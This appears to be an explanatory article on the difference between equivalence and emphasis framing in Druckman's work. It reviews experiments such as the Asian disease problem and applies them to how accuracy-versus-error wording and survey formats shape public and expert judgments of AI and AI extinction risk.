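# Equivalence and emphasis framing: Druckman's distinction and the study of AI risk messages

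## What is the difference between an equivalence frame and an emphasis frame?

A framing effect is a change in someone's judgment or choice caused by how a speaker or writer describes an issue. Psychologists, political scientists and communication researchers have looked for such effects in surveys, laboratory experiments and election campaigns, and more recently in messages about the risks of AI.

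The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard example in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual Asian disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programs. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B offered a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 read the same story with the programs worded differently. Under Program C, 400 people would die, while Program D offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would.

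If 400 of 600 people die, 200 live, so C describes the same outcome as A, and D describes the same gamble as B. The gamble has the same expected result as the certain option: 1/3 × 600 + 2/3 × 0 = 200 people saved. Someone who cares only about the average number of survivors has no reason to prefer any of the four programs, and someone who dislikes gambling with lives should take the certain option both times. Yet 72% of the first group chose the certain option, compared with 22% of the second group.

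Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people measure gains and losses from a reference point, and each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less than the one before it. Readers who see "saved" count gains from a baseline where everyone dies, while those who see "die" count losses from a baseline where nobody does. Saving 200 people feels worth more than a third as much as saving 600, which favors the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, which favors the gamble.

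Twenty years later, "framing" covered much more than this. The political scientist James Druckman quoted seven definitions from the social sciences and separated two effects that researchers had been studying under one name. Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, wrote that an equivalency framing effect occurs when different but logically equivalent words lead people to change their preferences. The wordings themselves, such as "95% employment" and "5% unemployment" or "97% fat-free" and "3% fat", are equivalence frames. Usually one wording presents the fact positively and the other negatively. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, also counts changes of unit, such as stating the same rate per day or per year.

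An emphasis framing effect occurs when a speaker stresses some of the considerations that bear on an issue (the reasons or aspects a person may weigh), and listeners then rely on those considerations in forming an opinion. For example, if the Ku Klux Klan asks to hold a rally, a newspaper can present the request as a matter of free speech or of public safety. Both descriptions may be accurate, but they differ in meaning, and a reader who thinks mainly about free speech may well reach a different view from one who thinks mainly about safety.

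Druckman also distinguished frames in communication from frames in thought. A frame in communication consists of a speaker's words, images and style of presentation. A frame in thought is a person's own understanding of a situation, including what that person considers relevant. A politician who talks mostly about the economy uses an economy frame in communication, and a voter who judges candidates on their economic positions has an economic frame in thought. A framing effect occurs when the speaker's frame shapes the listener's. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *The Psychology of Framing* but use the terms communicative and cognitive frames. Experimenters control only the message, so a participant can read an article about public safety and still be thinking about free speech.

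### Where framing ends and persuasion begins

Emphasis framing sits close to ordinary persuasion. Druckman drew the boundary in an endnote, following the political scientists Thomas Nelson and Zoe Oxley, whose example was a new housing project. Framing changes which considerations a person treats as important, the economy or the environment. Persuasion changes what the person believes on one of those considerations, for instance whether the project will help the economy or hurt it. In a later article, Druckman (2022), in *A Framework for the Study of Persuasion*, expressed an attitude as a weighted sum, which for two considerations comes to:

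Attitude = (v₁ × w₁) + (v₂ × w₂)

Each v is how good or bad the project looks on one consideration. Each w is the weight the person gives that consideration, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose a resident rates the project +4 for the economy and −2 for the environment, and weighs the two equally. The resident's attitude is +1, mildly in favor. A framing message might raise the weight of the environment to 0.8, which lowers the attitude to −0.8 even though the resident has learned nothing new about the project. A persuasive message might instead convince the resident that the economic benefit is small, +1 rather than +4, which lowers the attitude to −0.5 without changing the weights.

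The psychological effects of a frame are less distinct than the terms in the sum. *News framing and public opinion* (2012), an experiment with 1,537 participants, found that a news frame changed opinion both by altering how much importance people attached to certain beliefs and by altering the beliefs themselves. The change in beliefs was more prominent. Druckman now lists framing as one component of the content of a persuasive message. A participant's final opinion alone is not enough to tell which term has changed.

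### What the distinction has to do with democracy

Druckman drew the distinction because many scholars had taken framing effects as proof that citizens are incompetent, and he wanted to know whether they were right. He set two minimum requirements for competence. The first, called preference invariance, is that citizens' preferences should not depend on arbitrary features of how a choice is described. The second is that their preferences should not be the product of manipulation by elites, such as politicians and the media.

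Equivalence effects violate preference invariance outright. Tversky and Kahneman compared invariance to looking at two mountains, where a change of vantage point should not reverse which one seems taller. Druckman worried that if people back an economic program that brings 95% employment but reject it when told it brings 5% unemployment, an official who wants to follow public opinion cannot tell what the public wants. No one can defend the voters by arguing that they came to care more about the 5% than the 95%, because both figures describe the same outcome.

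Emphasis effects do not violate invariance. Someone who supports the Klan's right to rally, but opposes the rally after reading about the danger of violence, is taking a different consideration into account and may have deliberately concluded that safety outweighs speech in this case. It is still unclear whether the newspaper manipulated that person. To answer that directly, a researcher would have to know the person's real interests, or what the person would think with the best available information. Druckman instead asked how people process frames. People who weigh a frame can reject it, but those who absorb frames automatically have few defenses against whichever politician or newspaper reaches them most often.

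Those who argued that people take up frames automatically relied on accessibility, the idea that a consideration someone has heard recently or often comes to mind first and settles the judgment without further thought. Their evidence came from social psychology. In a 1977 experiment, Tory Higgins and two colleagues had people memorize either flattering trait words, such as "adventurous", or unflattering ones, such as "reckless". The same people then read about someone who had driven in a demolition derby, in what they thought was an unrelated study, and judged this person in line with the words they had memorized. Druckman objected that nobody in such experiments hears a speaker discuss an issue, so the results are at best indirect evidence about framing. When Nelson, Oxley and their colleagues tested political frames, they found no sign that accessibility explained the frames' effects, and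 participants thought consciously about how much each consideration mattered.

Druckman concluded from this, and from evidence on when frames fail (including his own experiments), that citizens mostly handle emphasis frames competently. His standard for manipulation is low, as he acknowledged. A person can weigh a frame carefully and still be misled if the speaker has left out what mattered most. The process behind equivalence effects is more worrying, because a 1998 review by Irwin Levin and colleagues that he relied on found that many of them work automatically, for example because a positive word sets a positive tone. Equivalence effects therefore raise both of his worries, while emphasis effects raise only the worry about manipulation.

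### Three cases that are hard to place

In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. Druckman was willing to treat survey wordings like these as equivalence frames if someone established that they are logically equivalent and do not amount to different questions. "Forbid" and "not allow" seem to meet this condition because they describe the same act. "Forbid" sounds harsher, but equivalence frames are meant to differ in tone.

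The condition rules out a more famous example. People tend to favor more government help for "poor people" and oppose it for "people on welfare", and several scholars had cited this as the same kind of inconsistency. But many poor people are not on welfare, and Druckman argued that the two questions may concern related but distinct groups. If so, a respondent can say yes to one and no to the other without contradiction.

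Druckman's third case is the hardest to classify. In an early survey, only 36% of respondents agreed that the United States should let in Communist newspaper reporters from other countries to send home the news as they saw it. Agreement rose to 73% among people who had first answered a question about whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters. Druckman placed this effect nearer to emphasis because he treated the block of two questions as the thing that varied, although the identical wording of the question about Communist reporters makes it resemble a pure equivalence effect. People who get that question first think about America and Communism. Having just supported access for American reporters adds a new consideration, even-handedness.

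Their answers may even be perfectly stable. The political scientist Dean Lacy proposed that respondents in such surveys can hold a single conditional preference throughout, in this case to let the other side's reporters in if it lets ours in. The classification still poses a problem for Druckman, because he noted some evidence that question-order effects work through accessibility, the automatic process he otherwise found missing from emphasis framing.

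### The dispute over emphasis framing

Fifteen years after the distinction appeared, Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) proposed in *The End of Framing as we Know it* to keep equivalence framing and drop emphasis framing. They point out that equivalence framing varies how a speaker presents a given piece of information, whereas emphasis framing varies what information the audience receives. When the content differs, an effect may arise simply because one message makes the better argument, and "framing" becomes another word for persuasion.

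They also see emphasis framing overlapping with agenda-setting, in which heavy coverage of an issue leads people to think it important, and priming, in which people then judge related matters by that issue. On their account, both depend on accessibility, and so should affect nearly everyone who sees the coverage. Framing proper depends on applicability, meaning that a description has to fit a mental schema the listener already holds, and it should have no effect on people who lack one. They concede that one of their own studies, Iyengar's 1987 work on news about terrorism, failed to separate framing from priming. It found that stories about isolated attacks led people to blame the individual terrorists, while stories with political context led them to place responsibility elsewhere.

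They propose dropping the unqualified term "framing" and rebuilding the field around equivalence frames, in pictures as well as words. At the very least, they want researchers to say which type of framing they mean.

The part of this argument that ties emphasis framing to accessibility fits poorly with the experiments by Nelson and Oxley. The complaint about content is harder to dismiss, and scholars who keep the term have mostly answered that the alternative is worse. In *News Framing Effects*, Lecheler and de Vreese (2019) call an equivalence-only definition "too narrow", since differences between news reports seldom come down to presenting numbers as gains or losses. That definition would also discard most of the evidence, since Brugman reports that about nine in ten frames in past experiments on political framing were emphasis frames. Lecheler and de Vreese do accept that frames with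 very different arguments and story lines may stretch the concept. Their example, a pair of stories about a Klan rally, one on free speech and one on public disruption, is nearly the same pair Druckman used to explain emphasis framing.

McLeod and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating a Diverse Paradigm*, argue that differences in content are part of what a frame is. They imagine two journalists covering a protest at city hall. One writes about the policy debate and reports the details of the policy, while the other writes about a riot and reports the arrests. An experimenter who removes these facts so that only the frame varies risks "defanging the frame" and underestimating its power. This is convincing as a description of news, but it grants the critics' main point that readers of the riot story who turn against the protesters may be reacting to the arrests. Flusberg and colleagues would see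 no problem with that reaction, because they regard framing effects in general as a sensible response to messages that carry different information.

### A two-step test

Two questions are enough to sort most pairs of messages, provided that both messages concern the same thing. ("Poor people" and "people on welfare" fall at this hurdle.)

1. **Do the messages state the same facts?** The way to check is to ask whether someone could accept one and deny the other without contradiction. If nobody could, they are equivalence frames, whatever doubts remain about whether logically equivalent wordings tell people the same thing. An AI system that reads 80% of X-rays correctly and one that misreads 20% are the same system.
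2. **If the facts differ, do the messages differ in stress alone, or also in information?** Stress alone means that each message points to a consideration its audience already knows about, and adds nothing new. One article about AI may dwell on lost jobs and another on new medicines. If readers have heard of both possibilities, the articles are emphasis frames and little else.

Identical material in a different order is a borderline case. It belongs with emphasis, if one follows Druckman on the Communist reporters.

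Many real messages differ in both emphasis and information. If the article on jobs includes an estimate of how many will disappear, its readers get a new fact as well as a new focus, and either could change their opinion. To separate the two effects, an experimenter needs another group of readers who get the same emphasis without the estimate.

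## How strong is each effect, and what weakens it?

The best-known equivalence effect, the 50-point swing in the Asian disease problem, is one of the largest on record, according to reviews that Druckman cites. Small changes to the problem can remove the effect. The psychologists Bless, Betsch and Franzen found the usual effect when they introduced the problem as medical research, but none when they introduced it as statistical research. The effect also tends to disappear when people have to give reasons for their choice, and is weaker among people with strong attitudes on the issue.

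### Party labels

People making political choices usually know which party supports each option, but the disease problem leaves this out. Druckman tested whether adding it would reduce or remove the effect of the wording. He first asked students which party they identified with. About three weeks later, they answered the disease problem, either in its original form or with the two programs renamed as the Democrats' and the Republicans'. The table gives the share who chose the certain option.

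| Label on the certain option | "Save" wording | "Die" wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 68% | 24% | 44 points |
| The student's own party | 74% | 59% | 15 points |
| The opposing party | 29% | 18% | 11 points |

Either party label cut the effect of the wording to a third or less. Both remaining gaps run in the usual direction, but each group had only 50 to 65 students, too few to show whether the gaps are real. Among students who read the "die" wording, 59% took the certain option when it carried their own party's label and 18% when it carried the other party's. That difference is nearly as large as the one the wording produced without labels.

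Druckman counted this in the citizens' favor, since a party's endorsement can give a voter relevant information. He conceded that the students might have exchanged one weakness for another, because a party can manipulate voters who follow it without thinking. The results showing that party labels protect against the effect of wording cover only students who identified with a party. Independents became more susceptible to the wording when the programs carried labels.

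### Real problems and real policies

Most experiments on equivalence frames use imaginary choices. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, instead used realistic figures about four American problems: distance from hospitals, high school dropout, contaminated drinking water and debris in fish. In January 2020, they surveyed 3,510 adults from a nationally representative panel. Some respondents read only about a problem, for example either that 80% of Americans live close enough to a hospital to get adequate emergency care, or that 20% live too far from one. Describing the same property positively or negatively in this way is called attribute framing.

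The negative wording raised concern on all four measures: anger, worry, perceived seriousness, and the priority respondents wanted the government to give the problem. On 7-point scales, average anger rose from 3.06 to 3.73 and seriousness from 4.26 to 4.74. Priority rose less, from 4.29 to 4.57. Across all four measures, the effect was a difference of 0.31 standard deviations between the two groups' averages. By convention, a difference on this scale, called Cohen's d, is small at 0.2, medium at 0.5 and large at 0.8.

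The effect was more than twice as large for debris in fish as for hospitals or drinking water, and debris in fish was the only issue on which the wording clearly changed views of government priority. The researchers chose facts that split about 80 to 20 because earlier studies had found larger effects for lopsided figures. A 60–40 split would probably produce a smaller effect.

Other respondents read the same framed statement and then a proposal costing $10 billion a year. Some read that it would raise the share of Americans living close enough to a hospital from 80% to 90%, and others that it would lower the share living too far away from 20% to 10%. Approval of the policy and willingness to support a petition or volunteer were almost identical under the two wordings for all four issues.

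A 1988 experiment by Quattrone and Tversky came out differently. They asked people to choose between two economic policies, giving everyone the same inflation figures. 64% chose the policy with lower unemployment when the outcomes were given as 10% and 5% unemployment, but 46% chose it when they were given as 90% and 95% employment. Halving unemployment may sound like a bigger achievement than raising employment by five points, though the policies in Sahn and colleagues' survey also halved the bad outcome, and it made no difference there. Perhaps people focus more on the size of an improvement when they have to trade it against something else, such as inflation, than when they judge one proposal alone.

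### Do "saved" and "die" state the same fact?

Critics have argued that the two versions of the disease problem were never logically equivalent. The philosopher Sarah Fisher points out that a person can survive without being saved. If Program A saves 200 people, some of the other 400 might recover on their own, whereas under Program C 400 people will die. On that reading, A is the better program. This ambiguity cannot explain framing effects in general, because they also appear with wordings that don't have it, such as the chances of surviving or dying during an operation.

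The psychologist David Mandel attributes the ambiguity to the numbers. "200 people will be saved" can mean that at least 200 will be, and "400 people will die" can mean that at least 400 will. Someone who reads the sentences this way has good reason to take the certain option in the first case and avoid it in the second. In an experiment described in *Communicating numeric quantities in context*, Mandel (2015) asked participants how they had understood the number. About 64% had read it as "at least" and 30% as "exactly", and the wording had no effect on the choices of the "exactly" readers. Participants reported their reading after choosing, though, so their choice may have influenced their answer.

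A more direct test is to add the word "exactly" to the problem. When Mandel did so, the gap between the two versions fell from 32 points to 16, but with about 38 people per group the drop was not statistically significant. Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013), in *Exactly*, repeated the experiment with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had used "exactly" in a classroom version for years. In two recent years, with 250 students, 63% chose to save 200 people for certain and only 25% chose to let 400 die.

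Another way to remove the ambiguity is to state both halves of the certain option, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not. Several studies had found that this eliminated the effect. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults, who each made four choices about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire. Under the standard wording, participants took the gamble in 23.8% of choices framed as gains and 47.5% of those framed as losses, a gap of about 24 points. When both options had full descriptions, the figures were 25.0% and 34.9%, a gap of about 10 points.

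Incomplete descriptions therefore seem to account for more than half of the effect, but not all of it. DeKay suggests that earlier studies may have missed the remainder because they typically gave fully described options to fewer than 100 participants. He tentatively attributes the remainder to tone. In the gain version, "400 people will not be saved" sounds milder than "no people will be saved", which favors the certain option. In the loss version, "200 people will not die" sounds weaker than "no people will die", which favors the gamble.

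### What a speaker's wording gives away

A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent sentences, because speakers do not choose their words at random. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025), in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes*, call this information leakage. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and listeners notice this pattern. In one experiment, participants poured water from a full cup into an empty one. When the experimenter asked for "a half-empty cup", they tended to hand over the one that had been full. Similarly, a doctor who mentions a 15% death rate may be hinting that other treatments do better.

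Inferences like these can produce a framing effect even in people who haven't seen the frame. Leong and colleagues (2017) told people that a basketball player had made 40% of his shots, or that he had missed 60%. Those who read "made" rated him more valuable. A second group estimated how a typical player shoots, and guessed lower when they had read "made". A third group saw the whole record, 40% made and 60% missed, together with one person's guess from the second group. Their ratings showed a similar effect, depending on whether that person had read "made" or "missed". People who knew basketball well, and presumably had less need to guess what was typical, showed a much smaller effect, but they responded to the framing of a medical treatment as strongly as everyone else.

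This is good evidence about attribute frames. It does not extend easily to the disease problem, as McKenzie and colleagues admit, because both options there are worded in the same way and it is unclear why a hint in the wording would favor one of them. For gambles, they argue instead that people often have no complete ranking of the options. Someone torn between guaranteeing that some people survive and trying to save everyone could reasonably choose either program, so neither answer has to be a mistake, even if the wording decides the choice.

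### The defense of invariance

Tversky and Kahneman regarded preference invariance as beyond serious dispute, and cited participants' own reactions as support. In 1984 they wrote that people who see their own conflicting answers are typically puzzled, and still want to choose differently in the two versions but also want to be consistent. McKenzie and colleagues object that this evidence was anecdotal. When the psychologist Deborah Frisch asked people who had shown the effect whether they should treat both versions alike, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another thought they should. In a later experiment by McKenzie's group, just over half of participants thought it was in a patient's interest to be influenced by whether her doctor said "80% cured" or "20% remain sick". Reading arguments for and against invariance made no significant difference.

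Majority opinion does not settle what is rational, but invariance has better support than that. Sahn and colleagues accept that a frame can hint at what is normal, but point out that the two hints contradict each other. If "80% safe" suggests that the water is better than usual and "20% unsafe" suggests that it is worse, one of the two audiences has drawn a false conclusion. Inconsistent choices can also leave people worse off. Kahneman and Tversky constructed a pair of problems in which people usually take the sure gain in the first and gamble on the loss in the second. Together, these choices produce a gamble that is slightly worse, and in no respect better, than the opposite pair of choices. McKenzie and colleagues doubt that such situations are common outside the laboratory.

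The effects still occur. The dispute is mainly about whether people who respond to a wording are at fault, and for attribute frames the argument that they are is weak. Even if those people are not at fault, Druckman's worry that officials cannot tell what the public wants still applies. A speaker can also exploit the habits that make wording informative, for example by calling water "20% unsafe" when it is cleaner than average.

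### Who can make an emphasis frame work

Emphasis frames openly give people something different to think about, and Druckman suspected that whether people go along with them depends on who is speaking. His participants read an article about a Ku Klux Klan rally that stressed either free speech or public safety and came from either *The New York Times* or *The National Enquirer*, a tabloid that people in a pretest had not found credible. They then rated their tolerance for the rally on a 7-point scale.

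Readers of the *Times* averaged 2.56 after the safety article and 4.22 after the free-speech article. Readers of the *Enquirer* averaged 3.35 and 3.29, practically the same. Only the *Times* article changed how much importance readers gave to considerations such as free speech. Druckman concluded that people rely on sources they trust when deciding which consideration matters most.

The conclusion is plausible, but the experiment supports it only weakly. Each group had 17 or 18 people. The gap among *Times* readers is about 0.7 standard deviations, but given the margin of error, it could be anywhere from almost zero to more than three points on the scale. The hypothesis also requires the *Times* gap to be larger than the *Enquirer* gap. The test of that difference gave p = .068 one-tailed, or about .14 on the more usual two-tailed test. An alternative model that treated the scale as ordered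 categories gave p = .045.

Prior views can also weaken or reverse a frame's effect. In an experiment by the political scientist Kimberly Gross, some participants read an article that blamed the 1992 Los Angeles riots on the individuals involved. Unprejudiced readers rejected this frame and became more liberal on race and welfare. Discussion can help people resist a frame, though not reliably. Price and Na found that people who had taken part in a public forum in Philadelphia were less susceptible to later framing on mayoral control of schools, but not on a cut in the city's wage tax.

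The evidence is mixed on whether political knowledge weakens framing effects. Kinder and Sanders found that frames about affirmative action had more effect on less informed people, who are less likely to have a frame of their own. Nelson and colleagues found that frames about welfare had more effect on people who already knew the arguments. Both results make sense if a frame works by changing how much weight people give to considerations they already hold. People who have never heard of a consideration cannot easily give it more weight, and people who know the issue thoroughly may have already decided how much weight each one deserves.

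### When people hear both sides

In most framing experiments, each participant hears only one side, but in politics people usually hear more than one. Sniderman and Theriault presented both sides to some respondents in two experiments within a national survey. In one, respondents read about the risk of violence, about free speech, or about both, and then considered whether to allow a rally by an extremist group. Those who read only one frame tended to follow it. Among those who read both, the framing effect disappeared and people relied on their general principles, so respondents who valued freedom over order supported allowing the rally. In the other experiment, people tended to support government spending on the poor when they read that it helps the poor get ahead and to oppose it when they read that it raises taxes.

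On this evidence, competing frames (opposing frames heard by the same person) protect people against manipulation. But Sniderman and Theriault gave both sides equal space, and Druckman asked how often that happens outside a survey. Some frames have powerful sponsors. For example, after the Supreme Court treated campaign spending as a free speech issue in *Buckley v. Valeo*, reformers found it hard to present it as a corruption issue.

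Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, studied competition between unequal frames. They tested adults and college students on two issues, urban growth and an extremist rally, and varied which frames people saw and how often. The quality of a frame mattered more than its frequency, and competition changed the influence of frames without eliminating it. A strong frame, meaning one that people find persuasive, can therefore prevail over a weak one that they hear more often. This qualifies the hopeful reading of Sniderman and Theriault's result, because hearing both sides cancels the effect only if the two frames are about equally strong.

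### The average across experiments

*Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2022) combined 138 experiments on political framing. The average effect on attitudes was d = 0.41, which is between small and medium. If opinions follow a bell curve, a random person who has read one frame will lean further in its direction than a random person from the comparison group about 61% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%. The average effect on behavior was 0.11, or about 53%. In experiments with competing frames, the effect on attitudes was 0.18, or about 55%.

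Averages like these can be too high if experiments that find no effect remain unpublished. Small studies are the main concern. With 18 people per group, as in the *Times* half of Druckman's newspaper experiment, a difference has to reach almost 0.7 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant effect in a study of that size will be well above the average of 0.41, whatever the true effect is.

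Amsalem and Zoizner detected no difference in strength between equivalence and emphasis frames. This is weak evidence that the two are equally strong, because few political experiments test equivalence frames. If these make up a tenth of the 138 experiments, as they did in an earlier count of the field, the comparison includes only about 14 of them. Equivalence experiments also differ in kind. Sahn and colleagues sorted the 38 in that earlier count and found only five that used attribute frames, and none that compared gain and loss wordings of a policy whose results were certain.

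## Does rewording the same fact or question change how people judge AI?

The cleanest tests of rewording in this area use equivalence frames, describing an AI system by either its accuracy rate or its error rate. Other experiments look like rewordings but also change what people know or what question they are answering.

### Accuracy or error rate

In a 2005 experiment by Lacson and colleagues, people searched for a target letter among other letters with an automated aid. They used the aid differently depending on whether they read that it was 80% correct or 20% incorrect.

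Taenyun Kim and Hayeon Song studied this question with AI in work published from 2020 onward. Their participants worked on a desert survival puzzle with suggestions from an AI described as 80% accurate, as having a 20% error rate, or without any figure. Later papers give conflicting accounts of the result. Hunsicker, König and Langer (2025), in *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts*, report that people accepted more suggestions when they read the accuracy rate than when they read the error rate. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, report no difference between the two wordings. Both papers report that people accepted the most suggestions when they read no figure.

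Vicente and Matute ran their own test with 175 university students, who played doctors diagnosing a fictional disease. The students judged whether each tissue sample contained more dark or light cells, while an AI recommended an answer. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60 samples, always ones with 40% dark cells. The students then classified 25 more samples without it. The table shows how often they misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong, and the AI error rate they later guessed.

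| What students read about the AI | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was off | Guessed AI error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of its recommendations are wrong | 13% | 7% | 27% |
| 80% of its recommendations are correct | 20% | 13% | 35% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% | 22% |

The data don't establish that stressing errors protects people better than stressing accuracy, although the abstract presents them as evidence for this. The 7-point gap between the two wordings during the assisted phase is about 0.2 standard deviations. With 64 and 52 students in the groups, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 points in the same direction to 4 points in the opposite direction. The statistical tests showed a clear difference only between students who read the error rate and those who read nothing, and only in the second half of the assisted phase.

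The last column also shows an unexpected result. Students who read the error wording guessed a lower error rate than students who read the accuracy wording, but they should have guessed a higher one if the error wording worked by making the AI seem less reliable. Guesses varied much more in the accuracy group, so some students in it may have entered the 80% they had read earlier as the error rate.

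Vicente and Matute's other two experiments tested a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The warning is not an equivalence frame, because the comparison group did not get this information. In the second experiment, people who read the warning misclassified about 17% of the samples on which the AI was wrong, while people who did not read it misclassified about 30%. In the third, the rates while the AI was on were practically the same, at 32% with the warning and 35% without it. Telling people about errors may help them resist bad advice, but the effect varies between experiments even when the message contains new information.

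Hunsicker and his colleagues studied the earlier decision of which system to adopt. Their 468 participants chose among three systems for use in medicine, hiring, credit scoring or criminal justice. The most accurate system gave no insight into how it reached its results, and the most transparent one was the least accurate. Half the participants read accuracy rates of 75%, 85% and 95%, and the other half read the equivalent error rates of 25%, 15% and 5%.

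The researchers expected the error rates to push people toward the most accurate system. This was reasonable, because cutting errors from 15% to 5% removes two-thirds of them, while raising accuracy from 85% to 95% looks like a modest gain. The wording made no clear difference. The odds of choosing a more accurate system were 19% lower among people who read accuracy rates, but the margin of error ran from 42% lower to 14% higher. The setting mattered more, with the odds of favoring accuracy nearly twice as high in medicine as in hiring or credit scoring.

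The wording did change people's opinions of the system they had chosen. On 5-point scales, those who had read accuracy rates rated it 0.17 points higher for competence and 0.18 higher for trust than those who had read error rates, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation each. These small effects may be slightly overestimated, because Hunsicker and colleagues excluded people who could not remember which kind of rate they had read or what the system was for. Some of the difference may also be reasonable, if people take a supplier's mention of errors as a hint that errors are a problem. Sahn and colleagues found a similar pattern for American social problems, where the negative wording raised concern but did not change support for a policy.

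Breaking a forecast down by sector can look like a rewording, but it adds information, because someone could accept a forecast for the whole economy and dispute the figure for one sector. Wu and colleagues ran seven experiments on unemployment caused by AI and found that people saw less of a threat when they read a separate percentage for each sector. The breakdown might reassure readers because many small percentages look less alarming than one large one, which would be an equivalence effect, or because they learn that their own line of work is fairly safe, which would not.

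### Percentages or odds

By far the largest gap in this area came from changing how researchers asked for a probability. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, ran a tournament on existential risks and a public survey alongside it. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median 2% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, and its superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting geopolitical events, gave 0.38%.

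In a follow-up, the institute showed people from the same sample ten events with known odds, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate for extinction caused by AI fell from 2% (1 in 50) to 1 in 30 million, a factor of 600,000. For extinction from any cause, it fell from 5% (1 in 20) to 1 in 15 million, a factor of 750,000.

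"2%" and "1 in 50" are equivalent, so changing only the format would have isolated its effect. But the examples changed too, and they can also influence answers. A person who thinks extinction from AI is less likely than death by lightning learns from the list that the answer should be below 1 in 300,000. The examples may also act as anchors, drawing answers toward very small numbers even if those numbers are irrelevant.

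The format probably explains part of the difference. Most percentages that people see in daily life are between 1 and 99, and writing 1 in 30 million as a percentage takes a string of zeros (0.0000033%). According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people also tend to see a 5% chance as less risky than 1 in 20. This is consistent with the higher estimates that percentages produced in the survey, because if percentages feel smaller, a person has to name a larger one to express the same slight worry. However, nothing in that finding suggests a difference of this size.

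Better evidence that the examples mattered comes from Ezra Karger, one of the tournament's organizers, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, a 2024 podcast interview. When his team removed the examples with the lowest odds, several people chose the lowest number that remained. Karger was unsure whether they were badly calibrated or only wanted to convey that the risk is very low.

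Examples can also push estimates up. During the interview, Karger asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting. Rodriguez first guessed less than one in a million, then changed this to 1 in 70,000 after hearing the figure for lightning. The answer is around 1 in 50,000. This is only one person and one question, but it shows how an example can make a guess more accurate.

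Neither the original survey nor the follow-up with fewer examples can show how much of the 600,000-fold gap comes from the format. Measuring that would require two more groups, one completing "1 in X" without examples and one answering in percentages after seeing the same examples written as percentages. At the time of the interview, the institute had not tried the odds version on experts or superforecasters. People who have thought about the question for years, or who work with probabilities all the time, would probably change their answers less. But even if their estimates fell only a thousandfold, 3% would become about 1 in 33,000.

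A careful reader might conclude that neither figure shows what the public believes, and Karger's own example suggests the same. He recalled that a journalist asked Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she was optimistic, then put the chance at about 15%. Many people seem to have a rough sense that the risk is low or high, but no number in mind until someone asks for one.

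These experiments change the answers people give rather than the messages they read, but those answers soon appear in messages. Citing the same institute and the same group of people, a campaigner could write that educated Americans put the risk of extinction from AI at 2%, and an opponent could write that they put it at 1 in 30 million.

### Tasks or occupations

Experts' forecasts also depend on the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that, by 2047, machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead, the forecast didn't reach 50% until 2116, 69 years later. AI has advanced so much since the survey that these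 dates are mainly of historical interest, but the gap between them still shows the effect of the question.

If an occupation is just a bundle of tasks, a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should not be later than the first. There are three reasons to doubt that the comparison is this simple:

- An occupation may involve more than its separate tasks, such as deciding which task to do next. The survey did tell respondents to consider what was feasible, not what employers would adopt, and to ignore any intrinsic advantage of being human.
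- Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.
- The question about all occupations came after questions about particular ones, such as surgeon. Respondents who have just pictured a surgeon at work may find it easier to think of obstacles.

The assumption about disruption seems unlikely to explain the 69-year difference by itself. The other two differences could have large effects, and the survey provides no way to separate those from the effect of word choice. Grace and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

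In a cleaner comparison from the same survey, some respondents named the year by which an event would have a given chance of happening, and others gave the chance that it would happen by a given year. Both answers are points on the same probability curve, so a respondent with a settled forecast should give the same curve either way. In AI Impacts' surveys, people who gave probabilities for fixed years tended to forecast later dates, which is an equivalence effect among experts on a subject they know well.

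The survey also asked about extinction in more than one way. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Among those asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, the median was 10%. Losing control is only one way AI could cause this outcome, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. But different people answered the two questions, and because many chose round numbers, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The averages were closer, at about 16% and 19%. Naming a specific cause may still have made the outcome easier to imagine.

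### When the number answers a different question

Sometimes the wording changes between the survey and the report. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. One question described slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI and asked the experts what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. The institute's report at first presented this as a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario.

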